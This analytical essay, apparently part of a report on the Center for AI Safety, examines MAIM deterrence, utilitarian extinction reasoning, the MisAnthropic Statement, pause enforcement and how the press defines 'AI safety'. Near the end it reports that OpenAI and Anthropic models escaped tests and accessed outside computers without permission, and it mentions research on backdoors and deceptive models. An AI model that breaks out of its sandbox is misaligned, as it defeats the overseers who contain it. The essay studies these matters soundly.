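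The main objection to the nuclear comparison is that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an unmistakable attack, while under MAIM a state has to act before the disaster, based on what its spies think a rival's computers are doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance. If spies correctly identify 9 of the 10 and wrongly flag 10% of the other 90, half of their 18 alarms are false. A government that acted on all of them would attack as many harmless projects as dangerous ones, and the victims might retaliate.

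The reply is that the early steps are mild. A corrupted training run kills nobody, so a government can tolerate some mistakes at that level, and inspections would reduce them. Hendrycks and his co-authors could also say that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without a written doctrine. This is a good argument for rules and inspections but a much weaker defence of the last step, because bombing a data centre by mistake could start the war that the strategy is supposed to prevent.

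"Superintelligence Strategy" also considered and rejected a moratorium. It argued that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would ban, and that without a way to verify compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. The strategy asked governments to restrain one another and left the companies largely free to compete. Wang's company sold training data to many of those competitors, so this plan was easier for him to sign than a call to stop development.

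### An argument against utilitarians

By September 2026 Hendrycks was also worried about the moral beliefs of people inside the companies. Utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing, and its impartial form gives equal weight to everyone's wellbeing. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warned that utilitarians at AI companies "imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs" and might risk human extinction to get it.

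The reasoning he feared is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a future in which people stay in control contains one unit of wellbeing, and that a galaxy full of happy machines would contain 1,000. A reckless project has a 1% chance of producing the happy machines and a 99% chance of killing everyone and producing nothing of value. Its expected wellbeing is

0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 10

which is ten times that of the safe future. Someone who accepts the figures and cares only about the total should therefore choose the project. Such a person needn't dislike humanity at all, which may be what Hendrycks meant by "compassion" in the title.

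The essay soon reached the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers had been among CAIS's first supporters. A post there, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, praised it as well informed and urged effective altruists to prepare an answer. The best of several answers in the comments accepts the goal but denies that it justifies the risk. A machine that escapes control will pursue whatever goals it has, and there is no reason to expect these to include anyone's happiness, even its own. In the example above, a utilitarian who could raise the chance of success from 1% to 50% by working slowly would multiply the expected wellbeing by fifty. AI systems might also be incapable of wellbeing, or might be miserable, in which case filling a galaxy with them would be worthless or harmful.

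Another commenter complained that Hendrycks treated impartiality as refuted because he disliked one of its conclusions. Slave owners would also have disliked impartiality's conclusions, and they were wrong. A third commenter discussed eigenism, the moral theory Hendrycks prefers, which gives more weight to beings more closely connected to oneself. According to the comments on the post, a table in the eigenism paper implies that a family dog matters about three quarters as much as all strangers from other cultures combined. If that reading is accurate, eigenism's implications are at least as hard to defend as utilitarianism's.

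These replies are fairly strong as philosophy, but they don't entirely answer the warning. It would still hold if even a few influential people did the crude calculation and ignored the part about working slowly. The person who posted the essay on the forum granted that some effective altruists sometimes think as Hendrycks described. Moral argument can't settle the factual questions of how many of them hold power at AI companies and whether this thinking affects what they build. Money and rivalry would explain most of the companies' haste even if nobody there thought this way.

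The essay warned the public about where impartial reasoning could lead, which was a change for Hendrycks himself. In 2022 he had wanted researchers to teach AI models impartiality and had ranked research problems by effective altruism's usual criteria.

### The companies promise to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 9 September, the day the essay appeared. He accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. Three days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow the development of frontier models because safeguards and regulation weren't keeping up. Other major developers backed him, White wrote in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The four biggest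 labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *AISN #83*, an issue of the CAIS newsletter, described the accord's commitments as voluntary (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The issue also covered the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

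CAIS broke with the companies just as they were starting to make similar arguments. The most likely reason is that none of them had made a binding commitment. A promise to slow down is easy to make and to drop two months later if it includes no figure and no inspector checks it. CAIS may also have seen an opportunity, because a company that has just agreed that the race is dangerous can't easily dismiss people who want to stop it.

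### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a website published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It mainly criticised Anthropic's work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories wrote that Anthropic warns such systems could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accused the company of exploiting a reputation for safety while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

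Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) organised the statement, while CAIS's announcement says it "joined a rare coalition" in signing. These accounts could both be true, since an organiser can sign its own statement, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to CAIS. Hendrycks's name comes last on the list of signatories. CAIS very probably did most of the organising, and "joined" makes its part sound smaller.

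The first list has 92 names, and about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November, according to the Swiss news site report by Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*. Hendrycks said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything", and the list bears him out:

- Thomas Dietterich, who built the ImageNet-C robustness test with Hendrycks, had been baffled by the 2023 statement on extinction.
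- Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, is known for work on bias and accountability in algorithms.
- Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expects superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it soon.
- Guillaume Verdon founded the "effective accelerationism" movement under the name Beff Jezos, and wants AI built as fast as possible.

The signatories include the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and three mathematicians who have won the Fields Medal. About a dozen other mathematicians and statisticians also signed, as did several moral philosophers, two novelists, a former prime minister of Nepal, and the founders of several groups that campaign for a pause. Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face and others represent open-source AI. Nobody on the first list gave OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic as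 a current employer, whereas staff of those three companies, including Amodei, had been prominent on the 2023 list.

Most of the signatories were not endorsing Hendrycks's views on extinction. Soares could sign because he thinks nobody should build superintelligence. Verdon presumably doesn't mind the speed of development, but he could object to one company controlling the result. The statement ends by urging people to reject Anthropic's attempt to gain power, without naming a law or policy, so signatories with opposite aims could accept it.

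### Is Anthropic racing?

CAIS set out three charges in its announcement, and Anthropic had already answered a version of each in other contexts.

The first is that Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as one of its main advantages. The company's own documents give this some support. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the share prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies rarely give investors such a warning about their own industry.

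Anthropic answers that it wants a "race to the top". A spokesperson told Nolan that it aims to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others will compete on safety too. On this view, somebody will build the technology anyway, and a careful company at the front can set the standard. Anthropic could also point to its support for a general slowdown. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that the company suggested in June that the world might benefit from one, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce it.

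September's endorsements are the best evidence for Anthropic's account, since rivals followed Amodei within hours. But they gave up nothing that day by doing so. Less than two months later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which roughly doubled the best previous score on CAIS's test of freelance work. The release doesn't prove that Anthropic failed to slow down, because nobody outside the company knows how fast it would otherwise have gone. Outsiders would have the same difficulty judging any voluntary slowdown. The history of xAI's safety documents also suggests that the race to the top needs legal backing.

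### Did it weaken its promises?

CAIS's second charge concerns the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for when it will slow development or strengthen its safeguards. According to CAIS, in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. People with quite different worries also criticised the change. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, said that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety". She thought the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on ordinary harms, such as chatbot errors.

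Anthropic continued to cite the policy after the change. When Coxon resigned, a spokesperson defended the company's "strongest safeguards", its testing for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and the policy itself, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company's position in June was that it would support a slowdown if others joined, which suggests why it might give up a promise to stop alone. In 2023, Hendrycks and colleagues had written sympathetically about the concern that stopping alone is dangerous.

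That difficulty is real, but it was just as real when Anthropic made the original promise. A commitment to pause unilaterally has value only if it still applies when pausing is expensive, so CAIS is right that the pledge is weaker. The signatories' claim that Anthropic weakened it "quietly" is harder to defend, because the change drew news coverage and public criticism. On the DealBook panel that same day, Hendrycks went further and accused Anthropic of having no safety plan. Taken literally, this is wrong. It would have been more defensible to say that Anthropic has no plan that would force it to stop.

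### Whose interests does its lobbying serve?

The third charge is about lobbying. CAIS says Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills, while the signatories accuse it of lobbying for "self-serving regulation", meaning regulation that hurts its competitors.

SB 1047 is some evidence for the first explanation, because Anthropic asked for several of the amendments that softened the bill. But it is normal in lawmaking to ask for changes before supporting a bill, and OpenAI, Google and Meta never supported this one.

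The second version matters more to people like Wolf, whose company hosts models that anyone can download. In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict such models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Axios pointed out that this left Anthropic alone in defending the sale of access to closed models, a business that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Restrictions on free competitors would benefit a company that charges for its product, but someone who honestly believed that dangerous models should not be available for download would also want them. CAIS itself had proposed in 2023 that developers demonstrate a model's safety before releasing it for download. Support for such a policy therefore doesn't by itself show whether an organization is acting in bad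 faith or out of concern for the public.

Anthropic told investors that its views on safety could be a liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quoted the prospectus's warning of "disproportionate regulatory action". Companies use prospectuses to list every risk they can identify, so this is weak evidence that Anthropic sacrificed its own interests for safety, but it counts against the idea that the company has only benefited from advocating safety. The signatories agree less about what the company did wrong in lobbying than they do about the other two charges.

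### Why one company, and why that day?

The signatories say they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company, though the statement's introduction admits that its rivals are in the same race. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US and signed the statement, makes this argument most fully in *Anthropic delenda est*. She calls Anthropic perhaps "the most insidious AI company" because it has popularised the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. If Elmore is right, a reassuring company can do more harm than an openly reckless one, since it persuades talented and conscientious people to join the race.

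Even so, a campaign against hypocrisy falls hardest on the companies that speak most openly about the danger, because a company that never mentions extinction can't be a hypocrite about it. CAIS spent 2023 trying to make it easier for executives to admit their fears, but executives who saw what happened to Amodei might now say less.

The comparison with xAI is also uncomfortable, since Hendrycks had advised that company until the same day, despite the missing safety report for Grok 4. "MisAnthropic" includes no measurement or comparison to show that Anthropic is less safe than xAI, although measurement is CAIS's main strength. Its signatories can fairly reply that "not safe" doesn't mean "less safe than the others", but many readers will have taken it that way.

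The statement made the news because of its timing. It also warned investors while they were deciding whether to believe what Anthropic said about itself, which is a legitimate reason to publish then. But American securities rules restrict what a company can say around a share offering, so Anthropic could not easily respond. The date and the pun in the title would have reinforced any existing suspicion that the statement was a publicity stunt.

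If the statement was meant to deter investors, it failed on the first day. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion when trading closed on 19 November, according to Nolan. By 28 November its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion, but share prices move for many reasons, and the fall should not be attributed to the website. The statement may have mattered more to researchers. More than 100 people, including Coxon, who spoke, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on the day of the listing and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company "most likely" to get everyone killed. CAIS had joined a dispute already under way among Anthropic's former allies.

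### An indefinite pause

At the DealBook Summit on 18 November, Hendrycks said he wanted governments to pause the biggest training runs indefinitely, according to Constantin (2026), *DealBook AGI panel*. Companies could still train narrow models, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They could also keep selling the use of their existing models. Their engineers would spend the pause making those models more reliable, closing jailbreaks and backdoors, and helping to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure. Hendrycks had proposed much of this work to academics as a research programme in 2021.

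The exceptions address the objection that a pause would lead to deaths by delaying medical discoveries. Hendrycks added that most frontier labs other than Google put very few people on healthcare, and that some had a healthcare team of one person or none. This is a fair point about the companies' priorities, but it is weaker evidence of what would be lost in a pause, because doctors and biologists can use general models that were not built for medicine.

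Hendrycks gave two reasons for asking now. He said the midterm elections had shown how strongly voters felt about AI, and that politicians in Washington could at last discuss a pause openly. His second reason was that companies had blocked narrower rules for years. That claim is partly right, since the industry helped defeat SB 1047, but three states have passed laws on frontier AI anyway. The industry has mostly avoided rules that would let a government stop a model's release, which were the ones Hendrycks cared about most.

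Max Hodak, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink and now runs Science Corporation, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". This looks exaggerated at present, because the largest runs need enormous data centres, which a government can find from their electricity bills. On the assumptions used earlier for SB 1047, a run of 10²⁶ operations needs 100,000 chips for about a month.

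But the objection gets stronger over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount needed for a given level of ability halved every year, about 3,100 of the same chips could do in a month after five years what 100,000 do now, and after ten years about 98 could. That is only slightly more computing power than CAIS lends to academics for free. An inspector monitoring every cluster of that size would need to visit a great many universities and small companies, and Hodak's description would start to be accurate.

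One of the exceptions makes this harder, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and an inspector who finds a busy data centre still has to work out which it is doing. Felix Choussat, writing on AI Frontiers, the site that published Hendrycks's essay in September, has proposed that the United States and China give auditors full access to the major AI companies. That would intrude on only a handful of firms, so it is a good answer to Hodak as long as only a handful can train such models. A pause of a few years might be enforceable this way, but an indefinite one would eventually have to cover far more people, unless it also slowed the research that makes training cheaper.

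Other countries are the harder problem, and the one that led Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to reject a moratorium in 2025. Voters' anger may make an American pause possible, but it would not help American inspectors see inside a Chinese military laboratory. Hendrycks could answer that the threat of sabotage would enforce the agreement, but the pause would then depend on the deterrence he originally proposed, with the same risk of false alarms.

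## Did press, public and policymakers come to see ML safety and catastrophe warnings as one thing?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) publishes its experiments and its warnings under one name. The 29 September 2026 issue of its *AI Safety Newsletter* covered talks between the United States and China, companies' discussions about auditing each other, and the new CheatBench benchmark. A reader who knew the field only from that newsletter would have no reason to see measuring models and campaigning about them as separate activities.

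People could merge ML safety and catastrophe warnings in several ways, each of which would leave different evidence. Journalists might write "AI safety" to mean the risk of extinction. Governments might use the word "safety" only for catastrophes. Researchers who test image classifiers might work as one group with those who fear an AI takeover, apart from colleagues who study discrimination. Members of the public might stop worrying about everyday harms after hearing about catastrophic ones. There is evidence on all of these, but it shows that an association exists much more clearly than it shows who created it.

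### "AI safety" in the press

In July 2023, two months after the statement on extinction, VentureBeat introduced Hendrycks as "a machine learning researcher" who directed a nonprofit. The rest of the article was about existential risk, effective altruism and experts who thought the "doomer" narrative got too much attention. The article therefore used the older label for his profession and the newer one, existential risk, for his cause. The headline of Goldman's 2024 report on his Scale AI post called him a "safety whisperer", which could fit either label.

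Hendrycks told the *Boston Globe* that AI safety "can, and does, stand apart from effective altruism". He was trying to separate safety from that movement, but not from warnings of catastrophe. VentureBeat quoted the remark and then pointed out that he received money from Open Philanthropy.

A comparison with earlier coverage can't show much, because CAIS was only about a year old when it published the statement and had mostly addressed researchers until then. The people who knew it best had already linked ML safety with warnings of catastrophe, as Open Philanthropy did when it described its 2022 grant.

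Mark Riedl, one of the statement's critics, complained to VentureBeat that existential threats were "often reported as fact", and that repetition led readers to think only dangers to civilisation mattered. But some prominent coverage was openly hostile to the idea of existential risk from AI. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public discusses risk, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* called the danger "purely hypothetical" and traced it to the fringes of tech culture.

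Both publications contrasted extinction with present harms, and neither confused accident research with warnings of extinction. Much of what ML safety researchers do fits poorly into either category. For example, a test of how well classifiers work in fog isn't about extinction, discrimination or surveillance. A reader who learned about AI from this argument would hardly know that such research existed.

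Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite Roe and Perkins's study of British news headlines as evidence that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That 2023 study has ChatGPT in its title, so the chatbot is at least as plausible a cause of the alarm as anything CAIS did.

By 2026, some specialist writers were using "AI safety" and "existential risk" as synonyms. Newton's (2026) column in the technology newsletter Platformer is headlined *The AI safety vibe shift*, and the line below the headline calls existential risk "once a fringe obsession of Bay Area rationalists". Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* identifies the field with "researchers worried about existential AI risk" who built an intellectual world outside the universities. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*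 describes a technical community focused on existential risk that issued warnings before building a broad coalition.

Reporters writing for a general audience tended to use plainer words. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) wrote that companies were warning that their products could "harm or even destroy humanity", and explained this without the phrase "AI safety". A few articles can't show how common either usage is, but they suggest that the two ideas are most closely associated among people who already follow the subject.

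### Do extinction stories crowd out other worries?

Critics of the 2023 statement feared that talk of extinction would distract people from harms that were already happening. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total:

- February 2024: 3,000 people in the United States
- May 2024: 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in Britain
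- June 2024: 4,800 people in the United States

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a short opening text. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

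Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened. These are the changes that the extinction headlines produced:

| Rating | Earlier experiment | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
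| Capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

If the distraction argument were right, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. Five of the six are positive, though only the February increase in perceived capability is statistically solid. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if all 69 were false, about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers also calculated stricter figures that allow for the number of tests. By that standard, the fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance, and the fall disappeared in the larger experiment a few weeks later.

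The participants also started out more worried about immediate harms. They thought AI was more capable of causing bias, misinformation and job losses than of causing a catastrophe, and that those harms were more likely. Even people who had just read about extinction thought so.

Factor analysis, which finds answers that rise and fall together, separated the existential risks from the immediate ones, so people who were worried about one kind were not simply worried about AI in general. But the immediate risks in the experiments were mostly the concerns of the AI ethics camp. Nobody asked participants about anomaly detection or corrupted images, so the experiments don't show whether the public confuses ML safety research with warnings of catastrophe.

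The experiments also can't rule out an effect from the news coverage of 2023. The first took place eight months after the statement on extinction, and the people in the control group had lived through the same coverage as everyone else. If that coverage had already made them less concerned about present harms, all four groups would have started from the lower level. Reading five headlines once is also much less exposure than months of news. Riedl's complaint was partly about research money and the time of journalists and officials, which a questionnaire can't measure.

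Still, this is the best direct test of the distraction argument, and the results went against it. The simple version, that frightening stories about the future make people care less about the present, is probably wrong for ordinary readers. Defenders of the argument would do better to look for evidence of distraction in budgets and legislative timetables.

Warning of extinction may also have been a poor way to recruit the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argued that messages about existential risk had not produced lasting public engagement, because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in an extinction story that relates to their own lives. The study tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rose more with subjects closer to their daily lives, such as jobs, relationships and mental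 health. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public over AI, so they had a practical interest in the result, but it agrees with what Hoes and Gilardi found.

### What governments call safety

Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes after the events of 2023, and both have since dropped "safety" from the institutes' names. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It said the institute would focus on dangers such as weapons development, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

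The Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported that this shifted the emphasis from safety to standards and innovation, alongside a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. That effort included an executive order that asks developers to submit new models for voluntary review instead of requiring tests.

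The British and American governments dropped the word "safety" for different reasons. Britain kept many of the severe dangers that CAIS writes about in scope but excluded a subject that matters to the AI ethics camp. The American government seems to have associated "safety" with regulation that might slow the industry. Neither treated it as a neutral engineering term, as it is in aviation. This fits the idea that the word had acquired political meaning by 2025, but a fight over regulation could have given it that meaning even without the extinction statement.

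Official usage elsewhere is broader. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A medical model that misreads a scan would count as a malfunction, so "safety" here includes small accidents. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had complained that the previous year's edition concentrated on technical control and existential risk and largely neglected bias and fairness. The 2026 edition's broad categories don't show how much space it gives to each kind of risk. Hendrycks had a small part in that edition, as one of about 70 informal reviewers.

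The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public AI incident database that classes events as "incidents" if they caused harm and "hazards" if they could plausibly cause it in future. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and warned of catastrophe, the database classed his warning as a hazard because no harm had yet occurred. The explanation in OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026) is marked as AI-generated, so it is poor evidence of what any official thought. The categories are still useful because they separate harms from predictions, regardless of which camp is worried about them.

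The narrow meaning of "safety" is strongest in the frameworks that AI companies publish for their most capable models. Silva and Oduro point out that these mostly cover the same three dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. Each framework sets thresholds at which the company must act, but most have none for discrimination, however widespread. The two exceptions are the chipmaker Nvidia, whose framework requires an ethics committee review for "unlawful discrimination at scale", and Cohere, whose framework covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory results.

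California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish frameworks of this kind, so legal duties are now based on the companies' idea of safety. CAIS has a better claim to have influenced that idea than the naming of institutes, because its Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, whose list of critical harms was very similar to the companies'. But before the California legislature voted on the bill, leading companies had already promised governments that they would test for such dangers. It is hard to say whether CAIS shaped the companies' definition, borrowed it, or arrived at it from the same worries.

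### How researchers group themselves

Ahmed and colleagues, whose research Silva and Oduro draw on, describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares convictions as well as methods for producing knowledge. Its members work on subjects such as alignment, evaluation and governance. They share a commitment to reducing long-term and catastrophic risk, and their sources of funding overlap. CAIS fits the description well, with its courses, contests, fellowships and early funding from effective altruists. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* uses the same account to argue that this culture drives much of today's research and policymaking.

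The published literature looks different. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed it in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) because they thought public discussion had narrowed AI safety to preventing extinction. They worried that this would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public about the field, and make people who doubted the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general.

In November 2023, researchers searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They then followed references from 11 influential papers. This gave them 2,783 papers, of which they kept 383 after reading. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data or damaged inputs. Other large groups covered monitoring and badly specified systems. The smallest group, on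 undesirable behaviour, included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk.

They use Hendrycks's technical papers as evidence that AI safety is a broad field. His ETHICS dataset and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* were among the 11 papers they started from. Both of their examples of research on noise and outliers came from his work on unfamiliar inputs and damaged photographs, which they chose because other researchers cited it so often. But they also list the CAIS statement, from his own organisation, among the texts that make the field look narrow by presenting existential risk as a defining feature of AI safety.

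The result depends heavily on the search terms. A search for "robust" returns many papers about noise, some by people who have never thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge leaving out the forums where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. Their review is good evidence that accident-focused research is a large field with old roots in engineering, but weaker evidence about what people who call themselves AI safety researchers care about.

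In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) start from a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. A study of biased hiring software would plainly count under this definition. But they argue that the definition doesn't fit the way researchers and organisations in the field talk about AI safety.

The other two bibliographic studies also had to decide what counts as safety before they could measure it, and they decided differently:

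| Study | Papers analysed | Is research on robustness "safety"? | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383, up to November 2023 | Yes | Most safety research concerns practical problems in current systems |
| Roytburg and Miller | 6,442, from 2020 to 2025 | Yes, together with existential risk | Safety and ethics researchers mostly collaborate within their own camp |
| Silva | 69,290, from 2020 to 2025 | Mostly no; it has a separate category | Safety papers outnumbered ethics papers in 2025, but few concern catastrophes |

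Roytburg and Miller collected papers from 12 conferences and sorted them using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then checked the results with a language model. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written at least two of the papers. Of these collaborations, 83.1% were between two safety authors or two ethics authors, compared with roughly half if authors were paired at random.

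This figure is less dramatic than it sounds, because of how they seem to have treated people who work on both subjects. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' with other ethics authors. Suppose there are 1,000 collaborations within safety. The first percentage then implies about 361 between the camps, and the second implies about 773 within ethics. The overall share would be

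(1,000 + 773) / (1,000 + 773 + 361) ≈ 83.1%

which is exactly the published number. The three percentages therefore fit together if the calculation leaves out every author whose papers matched both lists of keywords. Such authors make up 51% of the network.

Another of Roytburg and Miller's measurements also suggests a milder division. A chain of five or fewer collaborations links 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 16.9% of pairs with one author from each camp, and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. So a typical ethics researcher is slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from elsewhere in ethics. Roytburg and Miller are right that cross-camp links are less common than they would be if the labels were random, in which case the share would be 21.5%. But the word "camp" implies a clear separation, and about half of the regular authors work in both.

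Their method also can't test whether accident research and catastrophe warnings have merged, because it groups them together from the start. The list of safety terms includes both "distributional shift" and "existential risk", so someone who had only studied how models handle blurry photographs would be put in the same camp as someone who wrote about human extinction.

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort papers from ten conferences into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. They defined safety as work on highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe, and separated it from general robustness research, which they put under reliability. By this definition, safety grew from 34 papers in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. Ethics had 1,213 papers in 2025.

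Although the definition of safety was built around severe dangers, only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt mainly with deceptive models, controlling untrustworthy ones, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72%. Silva and Oduro's own concern is that the field ignores racism. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They conclude that safety researchers neglect both the harms they exclude and most of the catastrophes they cite to justify their field.

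The second half of that conclusion is too strong, because a paper's subject may not reveal its purpose. Hendrycks studied backdoors and adversarial examples partly because he feared extinction, but that work would be counted as ordinary technical research in a survey of abstracts. The 1.3% is a good estimate of how often researchers write about catastrophe, but not of how often they have it in mind. Accident research and fear of catastrophe probably overlap much more in researchers' motives than in their papers.

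### A crowded spring

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter in March 2023, Geoffrey Hinton left Google at the start of May, and the CAIS statement followed on 30 May. A survey or a count of newspaper articles from that summer would reflect the effects of all four events. Hinton also signed the statement, so even a perfect record of who read what would not fully separate its influence from his.

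ChatGPT is the strongest rival explanation for the change in research. Silva and Oduro found that safety's share of papers rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.0% in 2024. That rise could be a delayed response to the statement, but over these years safety researchers also worked increasingly on attacking and constraining language models, which required capable models. A student choosing a thesis topic in 2023 would have had an obvious new subject even if no one had warned of extinction.

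The association between the phrase "AI safety" and catastrophe is also older than CAIS. In 2022, months before the statement, Timnit Gebru published a *Wired* article titled "Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'". The quotation marks show that she already thought one group had taken over the phrase. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a study from the same year, reports experts' concern that stories about superintelligence and existential risk might distract people from pressing current issues. One expert blamed the vivid thought experiments in books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom, and others blamed Hollywood. The fear itself is older still. Tech Policy Press traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people.

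None of these studies isolates CAIS's effect. In principle, an experiment could do so by showing one group the extinction statement with CAIS's name on it, a second group the same statement without the name, and a third group a description of the robustness work, then asking everyone what AI safety researchers do. A historian could also compare newspaper articles from the weeks just before and after 30 May 2023, though Hinton's resignation would complicate the comparison.

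CAIS's influence is easiest to see in academic citations. Hoes and Gilardi quote its 22-word statement in full as a prominent expression of the existential view, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite it for a similar purpose. Academics who want an example of that view now have a short, official-looking sentence signed by famous people. Providing this standard quotation has helped shape how people define the subject, but it is a smaller achievement than spreading the view itself.

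### After Jacob Coxon resigned

Existential risk reached a far larger audience in September 2026 than in 2023, and CAIS had little visible part in the event that set this off. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's resignation post passed 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's very similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million in two days. By 10 September, Newton put the count for Coxon's post at 159 million, with another 41 million for the reply in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with him. View counts exaggerate readership because they include people who saw a post on their screen without reading it, but the difference between the posts is still striking.

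The message had hardly changed. Newton noted that Hubinger had been saying such things in public since at least 2022. Leike had also accused his employer of putting products before safety. But the audience and circumstances were different. That summer, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that some of their models had escaped from tests and got into outside computers without permission. An Associated Press report carried by PBS covered both these incidents and Coxon's warning.

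It was reasonable to put ML safety and catastrophe warnings in one story. The breakouts were accidents as Amodei and colleagues defined the word in 2016, meaning unintended and harmful results of how people had built and tested the systems. They were also small examples of the loss of control that CAIS had warned about. In 2023, a journalist who connected faulty classifiers with human extinction had to rely on an argument about future machines. By 2026, the same failure could interest both engineers who wanted better sandboxes and campaigners who wanted a ban.

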